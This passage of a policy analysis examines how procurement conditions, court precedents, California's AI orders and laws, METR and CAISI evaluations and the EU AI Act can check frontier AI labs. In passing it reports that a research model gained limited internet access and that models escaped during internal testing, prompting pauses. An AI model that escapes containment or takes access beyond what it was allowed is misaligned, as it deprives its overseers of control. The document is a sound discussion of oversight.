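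*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) limited the conditions a president can attach to federal contracts. President Clinton had ordered agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced lawful strikers, on the theory that companies with long, bitter strikes were unreliable suppliers. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order because federal labor law lets employers hire permanent replacements, and the court concluded that the president was regulating labor relations, not just choosing suppliers. It noted that federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people, so a condition on all of them would work much like a law.

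*Reich* depended on a conflict with a statute, and no federal statute gives AI labs a right to train models without outside scrutiny, so the ruling alone would probably not defeat the evaluator clause. It would become a serious obstacle if Congress passed a law that let labs decide whether to accept such scrutiny.

The cases about COVID-19 vaccines are a bigger worry because they concern the president's authority itself. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to add a contract term making contractors follow federal safety guidance, which required most of their employees to be vaccinated. The administration argued that healthy workers miss fewer days, so the government would get better service. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits all ruled against the mandate at a preliminary stage. They read the Procurement Act as letting the president manage the government's purchasing, but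 not the health of its suppliers' workers. The Fifth Circuit warned that the administration's logic would let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but the president ended it the next month, and the court later vacated its ruling. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

Under these cases, conditions become harder to defend as they get further from what the agency buys:

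- **Questions about the training of a purchased model** have a close connection to whether the product works.
- **Notice of a break-in by any of the lab's models** is also easy to defend, because the agency's own systems could be the next target.
- **Access to models the agency will never buy** is arguable. The government could reason that a lab that loses control of one model may not be able to protect agency data, but the same reasoning would justify inspecting almost anything.
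- **A limit on how far a lab uses AI to design its next model** would look to many judges like regulation of an industry.

Congress can remove most of this uncertainty by writing the condition into a statute, as it did with Section 889. Rozenshtein observes that Congress already puts conditions on weapons systems and contractor behavior. It could also specify which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must build into them. A president who relies on the Procurement Act alone can act faster, but contractors can challenge the order in court and the next president can revoke it.

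### What states and cities may require

States and cities have their own purchasing powers, so the Procurement Act doesn't limit them. Their main problem is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years, arguing that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because the policy's purpose was to punish labor violations, which Congress had left to a federal board.

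Seven years later, in the case usually called *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court approved a much narrower condition. Massachusetts was cleaning up Boston Harbor under a court order, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion, and its water authority required every contractor on the project to accept a labor agreement that ruled out strikes. The Court held that the state was acting as a private owner would to get one job finished on time.

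Lower courts have drawn two tests from this pair of cases. The first is whether the condition serves the government's own interest in getting good value, and the second is whether it is narrow enough not to look like a general policy. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has treated passing either test as enough.

A state that required a lab to open its unreleased models to an evaluator would have a hard time answering yes to the second question. But the test matters only if there is federal law to conflict with, and Congress can create that conflict quickly. Massachusetts had penalized bidders that did business in Burma, and Congress then passed its own sanctions. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the state's law because it interfered with the federal sanctions. A federal AI statute could likewise preempt state purchasing conditions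 unless Congress wrote an exception.

### California's order on AI vendors

California made the most prominent state attempt of 2026. On March 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which describes public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior." The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which companies that want to sell to the state would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and civil rights violations such as unlawful surveillance.

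The wording covers misuse of vendors' "technologies" in general, not only the copy the state buys, so the certifications could extend to company-wide conduct. They could also require so little that a vendor could attest by honestly describing weak safeguards. The three named subjects don't include escaped models or dangerous training runs, but the list is open-ended and the departments could add them.

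Another part of the order calls for reforms that would bar the state from contracting with entities that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This resembles Wisconsin's rule against repeat labor offenders. California has more freedom to adopt such a rule than Wisconsin did, because Congress has not reserved most privacy and civil-rights violations to a single federal board. If the state used the rule to punish violations of federal labor law, *Gould* would be a direct obstacle.

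The order also has the state's security chief review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If he finds the designation improper, state agencies will receive guidance on how to keep buying from that company. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) suggests that this provision raises questions about federal preemption. The law firm adds that the order doesn't have the force of law and doesn't require agencies to reopen existing contracts. The 120-day deadline for recommendations passed in late July, but a vendor has no obligation to the state until a department puts a certification into its contract.

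Lawyers disagreed about how much the order would matter. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest in its ambition." The Government Contractor (2026), a trade publication, expected the standard terms to broadly affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. That could happen with an attestation, since a company would probably write one policy for everyone rather than a separate one for California, but it is less likely with requirements that are expensive to meet.

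President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is unlikely to stop the certifications. An executive order can't preempt a state's purchasing rules by itself, and this one directed officials to exempt state procurement from the preemption bill they were to draft.

By autumn California had turned to public law. In September Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A week later he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In November his expert panel recommended mandatory standards and independent testing at every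 stage from training to deployment. It also recommended powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. None of these measures requires the state to buy anything. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, so politics may have contributed to the change, along with the summer's incidents.

### What has checked the labs so far

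OpenAI made two costly safety decisions in 2026 that no agency or customer compelled. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also chose when to resume training. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

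Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. METR's terms have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove nonpublic information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

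METR used that right. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on much of the reasoning, but they did learn of a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

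METR can publish its conclusions or stop working with Anthropic, but it can't order the company to do anything. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. California's panel proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. CMMC has the same weakness, since companies choose and pay their assessors, but a company needs the assessor's certificate to win the contract.

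This is where a purchasing condition could help most. Anthropic already accepts an evaluator, so a clause requiring it to keep one, on terms no worse than METR's, would be a small burden and make the arrangement harder to withdraw. It would also make it politically easier for agencies to ask the same of other labs. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, so the government can't enforce it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the president also plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety.

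Government testing has also depended on the labs' voluntary cooperation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. The arrangement worked well in this case, but CAISI would have had no power to delay the product if OpenAI had ignored the findings.

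Two laws already impose requirements on AI developers. One of them, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which purchase contracts rarely cover. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so the law works mainly through disclosure.

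The European Union's AI Act allows heavier penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, three times the ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. Both laws have affected company-wide documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit the California act and the code of practice under the EU act.

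Even these powers may not fully address risks that arise before a sale. The European act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the kind of internal testing from which models escaped. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Those cases could show how far the exemption goes.

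| Check on a lab | Who can compel it | What it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | Nobody outside OpenAI | Training, testing and release | The company decides when to resume |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic | Internal models and nonpublic data | Anthropic can remove evidence from the public report |
| CAISI's 2024 testing agreements | Nobody, since the labs agreed voluntarily | Major new models before and after release | No power to delay a product |
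| California's frontier AI act | The state attorney general | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Small fines and no shutdown power |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Models on the European market | Possible exemption for research |
| Company-wide purchasing condition | The agency, while the contract lasts | Whatever the lab agrees to | The lab can decline the contract |

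Congress has not passed a law giving an American regulator the Commission's powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a requirement that would have little effect on models the company keeps for itself. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering training and internal use. It would place government evaluators inside the labs, make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would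 take effect 18 months after it became law.
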